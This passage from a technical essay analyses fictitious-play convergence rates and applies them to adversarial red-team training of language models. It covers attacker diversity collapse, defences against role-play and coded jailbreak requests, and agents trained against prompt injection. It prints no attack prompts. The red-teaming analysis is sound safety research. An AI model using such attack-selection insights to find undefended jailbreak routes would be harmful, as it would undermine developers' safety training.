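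The ranking matters while the attacker is choosing j and the defender is still guarding against i. Other types may be as poorly guarded as j, but an attacker with a fixed ranking keeps choosing j. In Daskalakis and Pan's construction, the attacker instead spreads its attacks over the tied types until all types are equally common. The defender is then indifferent between all of them, so the inner game can start.

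The rate follows from counting the switches. D can rise by at most 1 when a player switches, so it rises by at most 2 each time the attacker moves to a new type and the defender follows. After s such moves, D is therefore at most proportional to s. Each move takes at least about D steps, because the new type has either fallen behind in the attack counts, which the attacker needs time to make up, or built up extra defences, which delay the attacker's move to it. If D grows in proportion to s, the number of steps t grows as s², so D is of order √t and the gap is of order 1/√t.

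Overshooting prevents faster convergence. A player switches to a higher-ranked type as soon as the tie appears, which leaves D unchanged, but repeats the old action once more before switching to a lower-ranked type, which raises D by 1. A player can move up a list of n types at most n − 1 times in a row, so each player adds at least 1 to D in every n switches. This gives a lower bound of order 1/(n√t) when both players start with a single action.

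The upper-bound argument requires the attacker to stay on one type until the defender follows. An attacker that repeats its previous action whenever that action is still tied for best also does this, so a ranking is not strictly necessary. With two types, Daskalakis and Pan's slow sequence uses this rule and also converges at t^(-1/2).

The table below compares the two ways of breaking ties, with values calculated directly from the update rules. Under the fixed order, both players prefer type 1 to type 2 and type 2 to type 3.

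| Attack types | Tie-breaking | Gap after 9 rounds | Gap stays at or below 0.1 from round | Gap first reaches 0.01 at about round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Fixed order | 2/9 | 60 | 5,000 |
| 2 | Daskalakis and Pan | 1/3 | 100 | 9,900 |
| 3 | Fixed order | 4/9 | 120 | 11,700 |
| 3 | Daskalakis and Pan | 2/9 | 170 | 163,000 |

With three types, after nine rounds (the number in the Go experiment), the sequence with the worse exponent has a gap half as large as the fixed order's. The difference in exponents matters only after hundreds or thousands of rounds. The proved bounds are even less informative at this scale. The 8/√t bound guarantees a gap of 0.01 only after 640,000 rounds, and the sequence with the worse exponent reaches that gap sooner.

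### Games in which ties matter less

Tie-breaking can slow convergence this much only for some payoff matrices. In *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) studied generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors, in which each action beats one neighbour in a cycle and loses to the other. When both players start with the same strategy and use the same rule, the gap shrinks at least as fast as t^(-1/2), even if an adversary breaks the ties.

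The reason is that after an initial period, only the next action in the cycle can catch up with the current one. A tie-breaker can delay the switch by a step, but it can't change which action comes next. In the identity game, by contrast, the attacker can move between any of the least guarded types. Lazarsfeld and colleagues also found that tie-breaking can help. In the version of the game where every win is worth the same, one fixed rule keeps D below a constant, so the gap shrinks like 1/t.

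| Game | Tie-breaking | Gap | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity matrix, n types | Adaptive, for both players | t^(-1/n) | Proof |
| Identity matrix, n types | Random | about t^(-1/2) | Simulation |
| Identity matrix, n types | Fixed order | t^(-1/2) | Proof |
| Generalised rock-paper-scissors | Any | t^(-1/2) or faster | Proof |
| Equal-payoff rock-paper-scissors | One particular fixed rule | 1/t or faster | Proof |

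Tie-breaking also matters for the double oracle algorithm, which repeatedly solves a small version of a game and adds best responses to it. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that the algorithm can take exponentially long. For extensive-form games, which lay out the players' moves as a tree, their proof requires adversarial tie-breaking. For partially observable stochastic games, where the situation changes at random and the players see only part of it, the result holds however the algorithm breaks ties.

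Breaking ties in a fixed order does not always prevent slow convergence in fictitious play. Wang, and later Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, built games that converge slowly even though no ties occur after the first step. It is still unknown which kinds of payoff matrix guarantee a rate of t^(-1/2).

### Ties between equally successful attacks

In red teaming, the attacker faces a tie whenever several attacks work equally well, which is common when its reward records only success or failure. The defender can face ties too, for example over how to answer prompts it has never seen. The tie-breaking rule for attacks depends on how the red team generates them.

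The attacker's habits may break ties between equally successful attacks. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacking and a defending language model together for 12 rounds. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each harmful request and received a reward of 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. Training compared each attack with the others in its group, so when all 16 succeeded, it favored none of them.

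The attacks nevertheless became more alike. After 12 rounds in three separate runs, their variety had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its original level, measured by the average distance between numerical representations of attacks on the same request. Meanwhile, the attackers' success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points.

A likely explanation is that training reinforces whichever successful attacks the model happens to produce, so its common attacks become more common. Tava did not isolate the cause, and in two of the three runs variety increased before it fell. If the explanation is right, the attacker tends to repeat a working attack until the defender learns to stop it. This resembles the rule of repeating the previous action at a tie, which keeps the t^(-1/2) rate in the identity game. For a developer, the more immediate problem is that the defender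 trains on a narrower range of failures.

Another approach, used in *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026), is to train an attacker to sample prompts in proportion to their reward, so that two equally successful prompts should be equally likely. The method produced 134 distinct attacks, compared with 17 for an earlier method of the same kind, and 92% of its attacks succeeded. Sampling this way is close to random tie-breaking, the case that Daskalakis and Pan simulated. It isn't exactly fictitious play, because the attacker sometimes produces prompts other than the most successful ones.

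The sampling method also affects which attacks dominate the training data, even when it has no effect on the gap. Moon illustrates this with a player whose two actions always earn the same payoff. If the player chooses the lower-numbered action at every tie, the average uses only that action, while random choices lead to an even split. A rule with one bit of memory can keep the average swinging between two levels forever. The gap is zero in all three cases. A small gap therefore doesn't ensure coverage of many attack styles, and a developer who wants that coverage has to make it a separate requirement.

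Search heuristics often favour diverse attacks. Some methods that Kwon and colleagues review keep an archive of attacks sorted by style and topic. The attacker in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) produces attacks in sequence, and from the second attack onward its reward multiplies success by a score for stylistic diversity. This reward favours the more unusual of two equally successful attacks. The diversity score does more than break ties, because the reward may also favour an unusual attack over a slightly more successful one.

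A diversity-seeking attacker's tie-breaking rule is adaptive, because its choice depends on earlier attacks. It resembles the first stage of each epoch in Daskalakis and Pan's construction, where the attacker spreads its attempts over the less used types. But it need not follow the rest of the construction, in which the attacker drops one type and sometimes repeats itself at a tie. The fixed-order theorem doesn't cover this rule either, so neither result gives a rate for such an attacker.

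An opponent who knows the full training history comes closest to meeting the theorem's assumption, because it could count how often the developer had trained against each type of attack and plan its choices many rounds ahead. But it would control only the attacker's ties, and the construction also requires control of the defender's. A developer who trains both models controls both tie-breaking rules and can choose harmless ones.

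The construction also depends on recurring exact ties. If defences' success rates differed slightly between types, and the ratios between those rates were irrational, no two types that had both come up in play could tie exactly. The t^(-1/2) rate would then apply however the players broke the few initial ties.

Finally, the adversary in the theorem tries to keep the duality gap large, and the gap includes the attacker's own exploitability. A real attacker would have a different goal, because making itself predictable would not help it break the model. At steps 12 and 30 of the three-type game, for example, the defender's average is exactly optimal and the entire gap comes from the attacker's predictable mixture.

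## Slow convergence without ties

In the identity game, slow convergence depends on how the players break ties. In the slow games of Wang and of Abernethy and colleagues, each player has exactly one best response in every round after the first, so there are no ties to break.

All the games in this section are symmetric, meaning both players have the same actions and payoffs. If both open with the same action and never face a tie, they make the same choice in every round, so one list of scores describes both players. An action's score is the total payoff it would have earned against the opponent's past actions. If H is the highest score, the cumulative gap D is 2H and the duality gap after t rounds is 2H/t.

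An action draws against itself, so the leading action's score doesn't change while both players use it. H rises only when another action overtakes the leader, usually by a fraction of a step. The convergence rate therefore depends on how often the lead changes.

### Why rock-paper-scissors gives t^(-1/2)

Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and both players break ties in the order rock, paper, scissors.

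| Run | Action | Rounds in run | Total rounds | Scores after the run (rock, paper, scissors) | H | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1 | 1 | 0, 1, −1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| 2 | Paper | 3 | 4 | −3, 1, 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Scissors | 5 | 9 | 2, −4, 2 | 2 | 0.44 |
| 4 | Rock | 7 | 16 | 2, 3, −5 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 5 | Paper | 9 | 25 | −7, 3, 4 | 4 | 0.32 |
| 6 | Scissors | 11 | 36 | 4, −8, 4 | 4 | 0.22 |

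Each run is two rounds longer than the last, so n runs take n² rounds.

The runs lengthen because the next action's score starts further behind the leader's. The three scores always add to zero, so when two are near H, the third is near −2H. After run 3, for example, rock and scissors are both at 2 and paper is at −4. Each round of rock adds one point to paper's score, so paper needs about 3H rounds to catch up. H grows by 2 over three runs, so each run in the next cycle is six rounds longer.

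After n runs, H is about 2n/3 and t is n², so the gap is about 4/(3n), or 1.33 t^(-1/2). A higher top score means a longer climb and fewer changes of lead, so H grows more slowly. H can grow faster only in a game where the climb keeps getting shorter.

### Three linked copies of the game

Wang does this by linking three copies of rock-paper-scissors, which gives nine actions. Payoffs within a copy are the usual ones, while payoffs between copies are small, from about 0.02 to 0.08, and form a cycle. While both players use copy 1, every score in copy 2 rises and every score in copy 3 falls. Eventually the best action in copy 2 has the highest score, and play moves there. Scores in copy 3 then rise while those in copy 1 fall, and so on around the cycle.

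The payoffs between copies differ from action to action, so they also change the relative scores inside a waiting copy. Wang chose them so that each copy starts its next turn at an earlier point in the ordinary rock-paper-scissors game than the last active copy had reached. In phase k, the active copy plays exactly as the ordinary game would between about round 36k² and round 144k². Phase 10, for example, reproduces rounds 3,708 to 21,126 of the ordinary game. Phase 11 then starts in the next copy from the position at round 4,476, not round 21,126.

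The rate follows from adding up the phases. Phase k lasts about 108k² rounds and adds 4k + 17 to H. After k phases, t is about 36k³ and H is about 2k², so the gap is about 1/(9k), or 0.367 t^(-1/3). Wang's simulation of the game gave a gap of about 0.36 t^(-1/3). After a million rounds, H is about 2,000, three times as high as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

The handover between copies has to happen in exactly the right round. The score that is about to take the lead rises by 0.06 in the last round of each phase, from 0.023 behind the leader to 0.037 ahead. Wang found payoffs with this property by brute-force search over possible starting and stopping points for the phases.

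These phases require particular starting scores, but fictitious play starts from zero. Wang therefore added a tenth action, which both players choose in the first round, when all actions are tied. Its payoffs give the other nine actions the required scores, with tiny offsets that prevent later ties. The players never choose it again because its score falls in every later round. Because no ties occur after the first round, the game refutes the weak form of Karlin's conjecture as well as the strong one.

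### A game for every exponent

Wang's result left open whether convergence without ties can be slower than t^(-1/3), and Abernethy and colleagues proved that it can. For every whole number k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k+1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap is Θ(t^(-1/k)). They developed the construction with ChatGPT and Gemini and verified it in Lean, a proof-checking program.

| k | Actions per player | Rate exponent in this game | Exponent in Robinson's bound for that size |
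|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 11 | 1/3 | 1/20 |
| 4 | 20 | 1/4 | 1/38 |
| 5 | 31 | 1/5 | 1/60 |
| 8 | 76 | 1/8 | 1/150 |

Each game contains the previous one unchanged. The first step, from k = 2 to k = 3, starts with rock-paper-scissors divided into phases. Phase q consists of 3q + 5 rounds of rock, 3q + 6 of paper and 3q + 7 of scissors, and it raises H by 1. The larger game groups these phases into outer phases, each with three parts:

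1. **Parent block.** In outer phase q, the players go through rock-paper-scissors phases q to 2q − 1. This takes about 13.5q² rounds and raises H by q.
2. **Endpoint action.** A new action takes the lead for one round when the last of these phases ends.
3. **Reset actions.** Six more new actions restore the relative scores that rock, paper and scissors need for the next outer phase.

Outer phase 3, for example, contains rock-paper-scissors phases 3, 4 and 5. Without a reset, play would continue with phase 6. The reset instead returns the differences between the three scores to what they were at the start of phase 4, so outer phase 4 contains phases 4 to 7. H doesn't go back down, because the reset leaves all three scores higher than they were then by the same amount, and only the differences affect the players' choices.

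The endpoint action serves to count rock-paper-scissors phases. It has the same payoffs as rock, except that it earns 1 more against scissors and 1 less against paper. Each phase has one more round of scissors than of paper, so the endpoint action gains one point on rock per phase. It starts the block just under q points behind rock, so it takes the lead only after q phases.

Its single round then puts the first reset action in the lead. Three of the reset actions lower the scores of rock, paper, scissors and the endpoint action, and the other three raise those scores to their new targets. Each reset action also raises the scores of the reset actions that follow it, so they take the lead in a fixed order.

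The difficult part is choosing the payoffs for the reset actions. In a symmetric zero-sum game, rock loses whatever a reset action earns against it, so the payoffs that restore rock's score during the reset also determine how the reset action's score changes while the players use rock. These payoffs must both restore the old scores and keep every reset action out of the lead until its turn. Abernethy and colleagues write these requirements as two matrix equations and prove that one fixed payoff matrix can satisfy both.

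The reset and the parent block each take a number of rounds proportional to q². After q outer phases, H is therefore of order q² and t is of order q³, so the gap is of order t^(-1/3). The resulting game can serve as the parent for the next step. Each step from k to k + 1 adds one endpoint action and 2(k + 1) reset actions, and raises the powers of q in both H and t by one. As in Wang's game, a setup action chosen once in the first round sets the starting scores.

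No single exponent can therefore cover all zero-sum games. For any a > 0, every game in the family with k above 1/a violates a bound of O(t^(-a)) on the gap, even if the constant depends on the game. A bound can still hold for all games of a given size, as Robinson's does. For games with 11 actions per player, the best exponent that holds for all of them lies between her 1/20 and the 1/3 of the k = 3 game.

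### When the worse exponent gives the larger gap

A smaller exponent eventually means a larger gap, but "eventually" can be very late. Abernethy and colleagues calculated the leading constants of their games after scaling every payoff to lie between −1 and 1. Two laws c t^(-a) and d t^(-b), with a larger than b, are equal when

t = (c/d)^(1/(a−b)).

For exponents 1/2 and 1/3, this is the sixth power of the ratio between the constants. The table below applies the formula to their games and to Wang's. Scaling reduces Wang's constant from 0.367 to 0.0046 because the largest payoff in that game is about 79.9.

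| Game | Actions per player | Long-run gap | Exceeds the k = 2 law after about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abernethy and colleagues, k = 2 | 4 | 0.108 t^(-1/2) | – |
| Wang | 10 | 0.0046 t^(-1/3) | 1.7 × 10^8 rounds |
| Abernethy and colleagues, k = 3 | 11 | 3.2 × 10^(-11) t^(-1/3) | 1.5 × 10^57 rounds |
| Abernethy and colleagues, k = 4 | 20 | 1.7 × 10^(-56) t^(-1/4) | 1.6 × 10^219 rounds |

These laws are asymptotic, so they describe the gap only after enough rounds have passed. For Wang's game, using the exact scores at the start of each phase instead of the law moves the crossover from about 170 million rounds to about 155 million.

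The two games with exponent 1/3 have constants that differ by a factor of about 140 million. Part of the difference comes from resets, during which H barely rises. The published constant for k = 3 implies that reset actions take up all but about four in every million rounds. Abernethy and colleagues chose their parameters conservatively to make the proof work for every k, and they don't claim that such extreme payoffs are necessary. They also mention a seven-action game with exponent 1/3, which is smaller than Wang's game.

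The crossover point also depends on how the payoffs are scaled. In Wang's game and the k = 3 game, the setup action has by far the largest payoff, although the players use it only once. If we instead scale each game by the largest payoff among the other actions, the laws cross much earlier, after about 290 rounds for Wang's game and 10^29 for k = 3. The 290-round figure isn't a usable prediction, because Wang's game is still in its first phase then and the law doesn't yet describe it. Still, a crossover in the hundreds of millions of rounds is partly a result of the scaling.

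The slow games also take a long time to reach their long-run behaviour. According to Abernethy and colleagues, the first outer phase alone takes about 10^67 rounds for k = 4, 10^351 for k = 5 and 10^1742 for k = 6. They could simulate these games only by proving that long blocks of rounds followed the expected pattern, then adding each block in one step. This let them cover 1.7 × 10^22 rounds for k = 3, and the final gap was within 0.006% of the predicted value.

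### The first thousand rounds

We can also use the published payoffs to compute the exact gaps after a realistic number of rounds. The table below shows them for three of the games, with payoffs scaled to between −1 and 1 and the setup round counted.

| Game | Rate exponent | Gap after 9 rounds | Gap after 1,000 rounds | Gap first reaches 0.01 at round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abernethy and colleagues, k = 2 | 1/2 | 0.230 | 0.0048 | 346 |
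| Wang | 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.0025 | 216 |
| Abernethy and colleagues, k = 3 | 1/3 | 0.222 | 0.0020 | 200 |

The game with the best exponent converges the most slowly of the three over this range. After nine rounds, the number used in the Go experiment, the three games are almost indistinguishable.

The k = 3 game reaches a gap of 0.01 as fast as any game with the same opening gap could. After the setup round, the gap is 2, the largest possible value on this scale. Since the cumulative gap can never fall under simultaneous play, going from 2 to 0.01 takes at least 200 rounds, and this game takes exactly 200. Both players then choose the first reset action for about 1.6 trillion rounds in a row. The cumulative gap stays constant throughout, so the duality gap is exactly 2/t. The t^(-1/3) law doesn't rise above 2/t until about 1.5 × 10^16 rounds.

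Wang's game shows the same thing on a smaller scale. In its first phase, which lasts 1,362 rounds, the players use only one of the three copies. The interaction that produces the t^(-1/3) rate begins when the players switch to the second copy in round 1,364. A run stopped after 1,000 rounds would contain only ordinary rock-paper-scissors, apart from the opening move.

A worst-case exponent is therefore almost no help when the budget is tens or thousands of rounds. The slow behaviour can start long after the last round, and a bound with a good exponent can still have a large constant. A developer would need a bound that includes the constant and holds from the first round.

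The quick starts in the table are equally poor evidence that red-teaming will converge quickly. They depend on a setup action whose payoff is much larger than the others, and the theorems don't rule out other games that are slow from the beginning. A developer also can't safely extrapolate from early progress. In the k = 3 game, someone who measured the gap for the first trillion rounds would wrongly conclude that it keeps shrinking like 1/t.

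### Games where t^(-1/2) is guaranteed

Markakis and Santorinaios list two families of games in which researchers have verified Karlin's rate, both mentioned in the previous section: diagonal matrices and the generalised rock-paper-scissors of Lazarsfeld and colleagues. In the second family, three or more actions form a circle, and actions that aren't neighbours draw. The stakes can differ between pairs of neighbours.

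Their proof extends the argument for three actions. Once H has risen above its initial value, only the action that beats the current one can overtake it, so play cycles through the actions in a fixed order. Each change of lead raises H by at most the largest payoff, and each run lasts for a number of rounds at least proportional to H, apart from a constant. If H rises at every change, K runs take on the order of K² rounds while H grows no faster than K, which gives the t^(-1/2) rate. If H stays level at some changes, the gap can shrink faster.

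The fixed order rules out the resets that slow down the other games. In Wang's game, the scores in an unused copy all change while the players use another copy, so its relative scores can change before the players return to it. In the circular games, an action that isn't next to the current one keeps the same score, so nothing can reduce how far its score must later rise.

The same reasoning covers gradient descent, a method closer to ordinary machine learning, which adjusts a mixed strategy toward higher payoff. Lazarsfeld and colleagues proved that it also reaches a rate of t^(-1/2) in these games from almost all starting points, provided the step size is fixed and large enough. Play then cycles through the actions in the same order, with at most a few steps of mixed play between one action and the next.

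Both results assume identical players. This assumption could fit a game-playing program trained against a copy of itself, but an attacker who writes prompts and a defender who answers them have different actions. The diagonal result allows separate roles, but it requires each defence to work against exactly one type of attack. The theorem would not cover a safety measure that blocks several types at once, because that would put payoffs off the diagonal.

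Abernethy and colleagues leave open which structural properties of a payoff matrix guarantee Karlin's rate in general, and how slowly fictitious play can converge in a game with n actions when a fixed rule breaks ties. The convergence exponent in their games is about 1/√n, well above the 1/(2n − 2) in Robinson's bound.

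## Where adversarial training departs from fictitious play

The rates in the previous three sections hold for players who follow the fictitious play rule exactly. Adversarial training departs from that rule in six ways, and each can change how many rounds training takes.

| What the theorems assume | What training usually does | Possible effect on the number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Each player finds an exact best response | Each side trains for a limited number of steps | More rounds, or an early stop that looks like success |
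| The list of actions is fixed and finite | Networks write free text, and products gain new features | Fewer if one fix covers many prompts, more if new attacks keep appearing |
| Each player adds one action per step | A round adds a large batch of attacks | Fewer if the batch is varied |
| All past actions count equally | Some loops keep every attack, others only recent ones | Either way, and play may never settle |
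| The result is the average strategy | The developer ships the latest network | The proved rates don't cover that network |
| The payoffs are strictly opposed | Developers also reward helpfulness | Possibly no upper limit at all |

### Training that stops short of a best response

In fictitious play, finding a best response means picking the largest or smallest number in a list. In adversarial training it means training a network, and developers often stop after a fixed number of steps. *Adversarial Preference Learning for Robust LLM Alignment* (2025) gave the attacker and the defender eight optimisation steps each per iteration. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) ran four rounds, with 200 attacker steps in each of the first two and 100 in each of the last two. These step counts don't guarantee that either side finds its best response.

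Fictitious play tolerates some error. Leslie and Collins proved in 2006 that it still converges with approximate best responses, as Heinrich and Silver (2016) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*. The errors have to shrink to zero over time, and the result gives no rate. Heinrich and Silver also added noise to their best-response calculation, which with some probability used the value of a random action instead of the best one. More noise meant worse performance, but play kept improving at every noise level they tried.

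Blind spots in the attacker do more harm than random errors. If the attacker in the two-type game never discovers coded requests, the defender learns to prepare for role-play every time. All the attacks in training then fail, so the measured gap is zero and training ends early, even though the defender's true exploitability is 0.5, the highest possible in this game.

Learned attackers tend to narrow their search. In a second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) followed attackers for 24 iterations. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so an attacker gains by staying close to what already works. By iteration 12, the attacks scored 0.496 for retained variety against a frozen defender and 0.891 against one that kept training. Updating the defender delayed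 the narrowing but didn't prevent it.

### Long lists of actions, added in bulk

Robinson's bound applies to a payoff matrix of known size. In training, a defender's action is a whole network, so a complete matrix would be far too large for the bound to be useful. But one update can change the model's responses to many prompts. A model that learns to refuse one role-play request will often refuse close variants, so the developer doesn't need a separate round for each prompt.

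The list of actions can also grow. Wallace and colleagues expect to extend their attacker as OpenAI trains its production models on more domains, and a new tool can make possible attacks that no earlier round contained. Fictitious play adapts slowly to new attacks. Suppose the two-type game has run for 100 rounds, with each attack and each defence used 50 times, and a third attack type appears. The attacker switches to it immediately, because no past defence covers it. The defender responds to the average of all past attacks, so it keeps guarding against the old types for about 50 more rounds, whereas a developer who trained on the newest attacks would respond in one round.

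A red-team round also adds much more than one action. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a loop in which the attacker writes K candidate attacks for each of G goals, for G × K attempts per round. Volume alone doesn't speed up fictitious play. If both players add 1,000 copies of their best response each round, every count is 1,000 times larger, but the averages and the gap are unchanged.

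Varied batches can speed up convergence. In the first round of the two-type game, every action is a best response, so if both players split their batches evenly, they reach equilibrium immediately. But all the attacks in a batch respond to the same defender, so a batch of 1,000 attacks is not equivalent to 1,000 rounds, in which the defender could respond to each attack before the next one.

### Answering the whole history or only the latest opponent

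Fictitious play weights all past actions equally. A developer who trains only on the latest attacks is instead using iterated best response, in which each side responds only to the opponent's most recent strategy.

Some training loops follow fictitious play for only one player. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, trained a web-browsing agent to resist prompt injections with a method called ARLAS. The agent faces attackers drawn uniformly from all earlier iterations, while the attacker faces only the newest agent. They wanted to avoid a cycle in which the agent learns to resist one pattern of attack, forgets how to resist another, and has to relearn it when the attacker returns to the earlier pattern.

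A small change to the two-type game shows how much these choices matter. Suppose that preparing for code now stops only half of coded requests:

| | Role-play attack | Coded attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for role-play | 1 | 0 |
| Prepare for code | 0 | 1/2 |

The value of this game is 1/3, and the best defender prepares for role-play a third of the time. If the players take turns, the strategies have the following long-run exploitability.

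| Who answers what | Average of past attackers | Average of past defenders | Latest defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answer the whole history | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Both answer only the latest opponent | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| Defender answers the history, attacker answers the latest defender | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

When both players answer only the latest opponent, they alternate between the two types forever. Both averages settle at an even split, which is wrong for this game, and further rounds don't improve them. The last row copies the arrangement in ARLAS. The average of the past attacks approaches the attacker's best mixture, but the average of the past defenders doesn't approach the defender's best mixture, because the attacker never trains against that average. The defenders' average is worse than when both players answer only the latest opponent.

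This matrix omits the fact that a real agent reads the injected text before it acts, which may matter more in practice. One network might therefore learn to resist both patterns. Training on old attacks would then help keep the agent from forgetting how to resist them, which is the purpose it serves in ARLAS.

A developer can also compromise by giving the newest strategy a constant weight, so that old ones fade gradually. Heinrich and Silver tried this with an exact form of fictitious play. Smaller weights slowed early progress but led to better final performance. With any constant weight, performance seemed to level off, whereas the usual weight of 1/t lets the average keep improving.

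### A classifier that flips every round

Training only against the latest attack can prevent a model from ever converging, even when a good solution exists. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues proved this for a simple zero-sum game in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2023). The defender uses a linear classifier, which multiplies each input feature by a weight and predicts class +1 or −1 from the sign of the sum. The attacker tries to raise the classifier's loss by shifting each feature by up to ε.

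Each feature has mean μ in class +1 and −μ in class −1. The feature is "non-robust" if the size of μ is at most ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse what it indicates. In one of their experiments, the non-robust features had μ = 0.01 and ε was 0.02. Suppose the classifier starts with a positive weight on such a feature. In class +1, the following happens:

1. The attacker shifts the feature down by 0.02, so its mean becomes −0.01.
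2. The classifier retrains on the shifted data, in which the feature points the other way, and gives it a negative weight.
3. The attacker shifts the feature up by 0.02 from its original position, so its mean becomes 0.03.
4. The classifier gives it a positive weight again, and the cycle restarts.

Balcan and colleagues proved that the weight on a non-robust feature can never be positive, or negative, for two rounds in a row. If there are enough of these features and a strong enough penalty on large weights, the classifier never converges.

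Yet the game has an equilibrium, and its unique classifier gives zero weight to every non-robust feature. The equilibrium attack shifts each of these features by its mean, 0.01 in the example, which removes the signal without reversing it. A pool of past attacks could have a similar effect. If three-quarters of them shifted the feature down by 0.02 and a quarter shifted it up by the same amount, its mean would also be zero. Training on accumulated attacks might therefore avoid the cycle, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

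Their own solution, optimal adversarial training, removes the alternation altogether. The worst attack on a linear classifier has a simple formula: shift each feature by ε against the sign of its weight. Substituting this into the loss for an input x with label y and weights w gives

max(0, 1 − y w·x + ε Σ|w_i|).

Training then minimises the average of this loss plus the usual penalty on large weights. It tests each candidate classifier against an attack aimed at that candidate, rather than at its predecessor. Each unit of weight on the non-robust feature above adds 0.01 to the expected score for the correct class, but the attack subtracts 0.02, so the best weight is zero.

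Balcan and colleagues compared ordinary and optimal adversarial training on artificial data with one robust feature, correct 70% of the time, and about 2,000 non-robust ones. The ordinary method had 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack, while the optimal method had 70% on both. In a second experiment, on handwritten zeros and ones, accuracy under attack after ten rounds was about 20% for the ordinary method and 80% for the optimal one.

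Taking more gradient steps in each round made the ordinary method less robust. With one step per round, it was about as robust as the optimal method. A second step lowered its accuracy under attack by 10%, and a third by almost 20%. This is probably because a classifier that moves only part of the way towards its best response doesn't flip as far. Inexact best responses can therefore help when the defender responds only to the latest attack.

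This game can take infinitely many rounds or none, depending on how the developer updates the classifier. But optimal adversarial training isn't possible for language models, because no formula gives the worst prompt and the developer has to search for it.

### Shipping one network

The convergence theorems apply to an equal mixture of all past defenders. To deploy that mixture, a developer would have to keep every past model and pick one at random for each conversation. Developers usually ship a single network instead. *Active Attacks* (2025) pools the attacks from every round and trains the final model on all of them. Wang and colleagues also keep only the final agent.

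Training on all past attacks produces a best response to the average attacker, which can be very different from the average defender. For example, after six rounds of the original attacker-defender game, the defender's average strategy is optimal, but the best response to the attacks so far is to prepare for code every time, so role-play would always succeed. Running more rounds improves the average strategies but not the latest defender.

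Heinrich and Silver saw the same problem when they tested DQN, a standard reinforcement learning method that trains a network from rewards, in a small poker game. DQN learned a best response to stored experience, and its strategy was highly exploitable. Its average behaviour didn't approach equilibrium either. They attributed this to the stored experience, which covered too few situations.

Deploying a random mixture also has a weakness, because the payoff matrix allows the attacker only one attempt per round, while a real attacker can retry. If half of the stored models resist a certain attack and each conversation uses a new random choice of model, an attacker who tries it in ten conversations has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing every time.

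A single network is enough if the defender has an optimal strategy that doesn't mix, as in the game of Balcan and colleagues. A chatbot may also have such a strategy if it can read each prompt and then choose the right answer, which is how *MAGIC* (2026) models the game. Even so, the proven rates apply to the average, so they don't show how quickly the latest network would reach that strategy.

### Methods that keep the history on purpose

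Heinrich and Silver's neural fictitious self-play handles the averaging problem by giving each player two networks. One learns to beat the opponents' past behaviour, while the other approximates the player's average strategy by learning to imitate the player's past best responses. During training, each player follows the average network 90% of the time and the best-response network 10% of the time.

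The imitation network learns from a uniform random sample of the player's past best responses, which gives old and new choices equal weight. When Heinrich and Silver replaced the sample with a window of recent play, learning diverged. With the full method, exploitability in the small poker game fell to 0.06, which exact fictitious play typically reaches after about 1,000 iterations. A developer could ship a similar approximation of the average defender, but it would also imitate the weak early versions.

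Other methods change how much each past opponent counts. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles, which treat each trained network as one action in a small matrix game. Every round has three steps:

1. Play the two sides' networks against each other and record the average payoffs in a table.
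2. Use the table to choose a mixture of each side's networks.
3. Train a new network for each side against the opponent's mixture, and add it to the table.

The rule in step 2 determines the algorithm. Putting all the weight on the newest network gives iterated best response, equal weights give fictitious play, and using the equilibrium of the table gives the double oracle algorithm.

The choice can greatly change the number of rounds. Suppose both sides of the original two-type game start with only role-play. Under double oracle, the attacker adds coded requests in round 1 and the defender adds the matching defence in round 2, after which the table's equilibrium solves the game exactly. Fictitious play takes 50 rounds to reach a gap of 0.1. However, Lanctot and colleagues note that double oracle has to add every strategy in the game in the worst case. Even rock-paper-scissors requires all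 three strategies.

The convergence rates proved for fictitious play do not apply to two methods that modify it. AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program that DeepMind presented in 2019, used prioritised fictitious self-play, which picked past opponents more often if they still tended to beat the current agent. Goldstein and Brown (2022), in *Converging to Unexploitable Policies in Continuous Control Adversarial Games*, kept the opponent's mixture but also trained each new response against an opponent that adapts to it. This lowered exploitability faster than ordinary fictitious self-play in four test domains.

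Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied policy-space response oracles to language models in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*. In their Red Teaming Game, they built up populations of attackers and defenders, scored conversations between them for toxicity, and used equilibrium solvers and fictitious play to choose the mixture over each population.

Fictitious play runs inside each round, on a small table of scores. Each step computes an exact best response and takes almost no compute. Most of the compute goes to training new models, which happens once per round. If fictitious play converged slowly on the table, the developer would need more steps within a round but not necessarily more red-team rounds.

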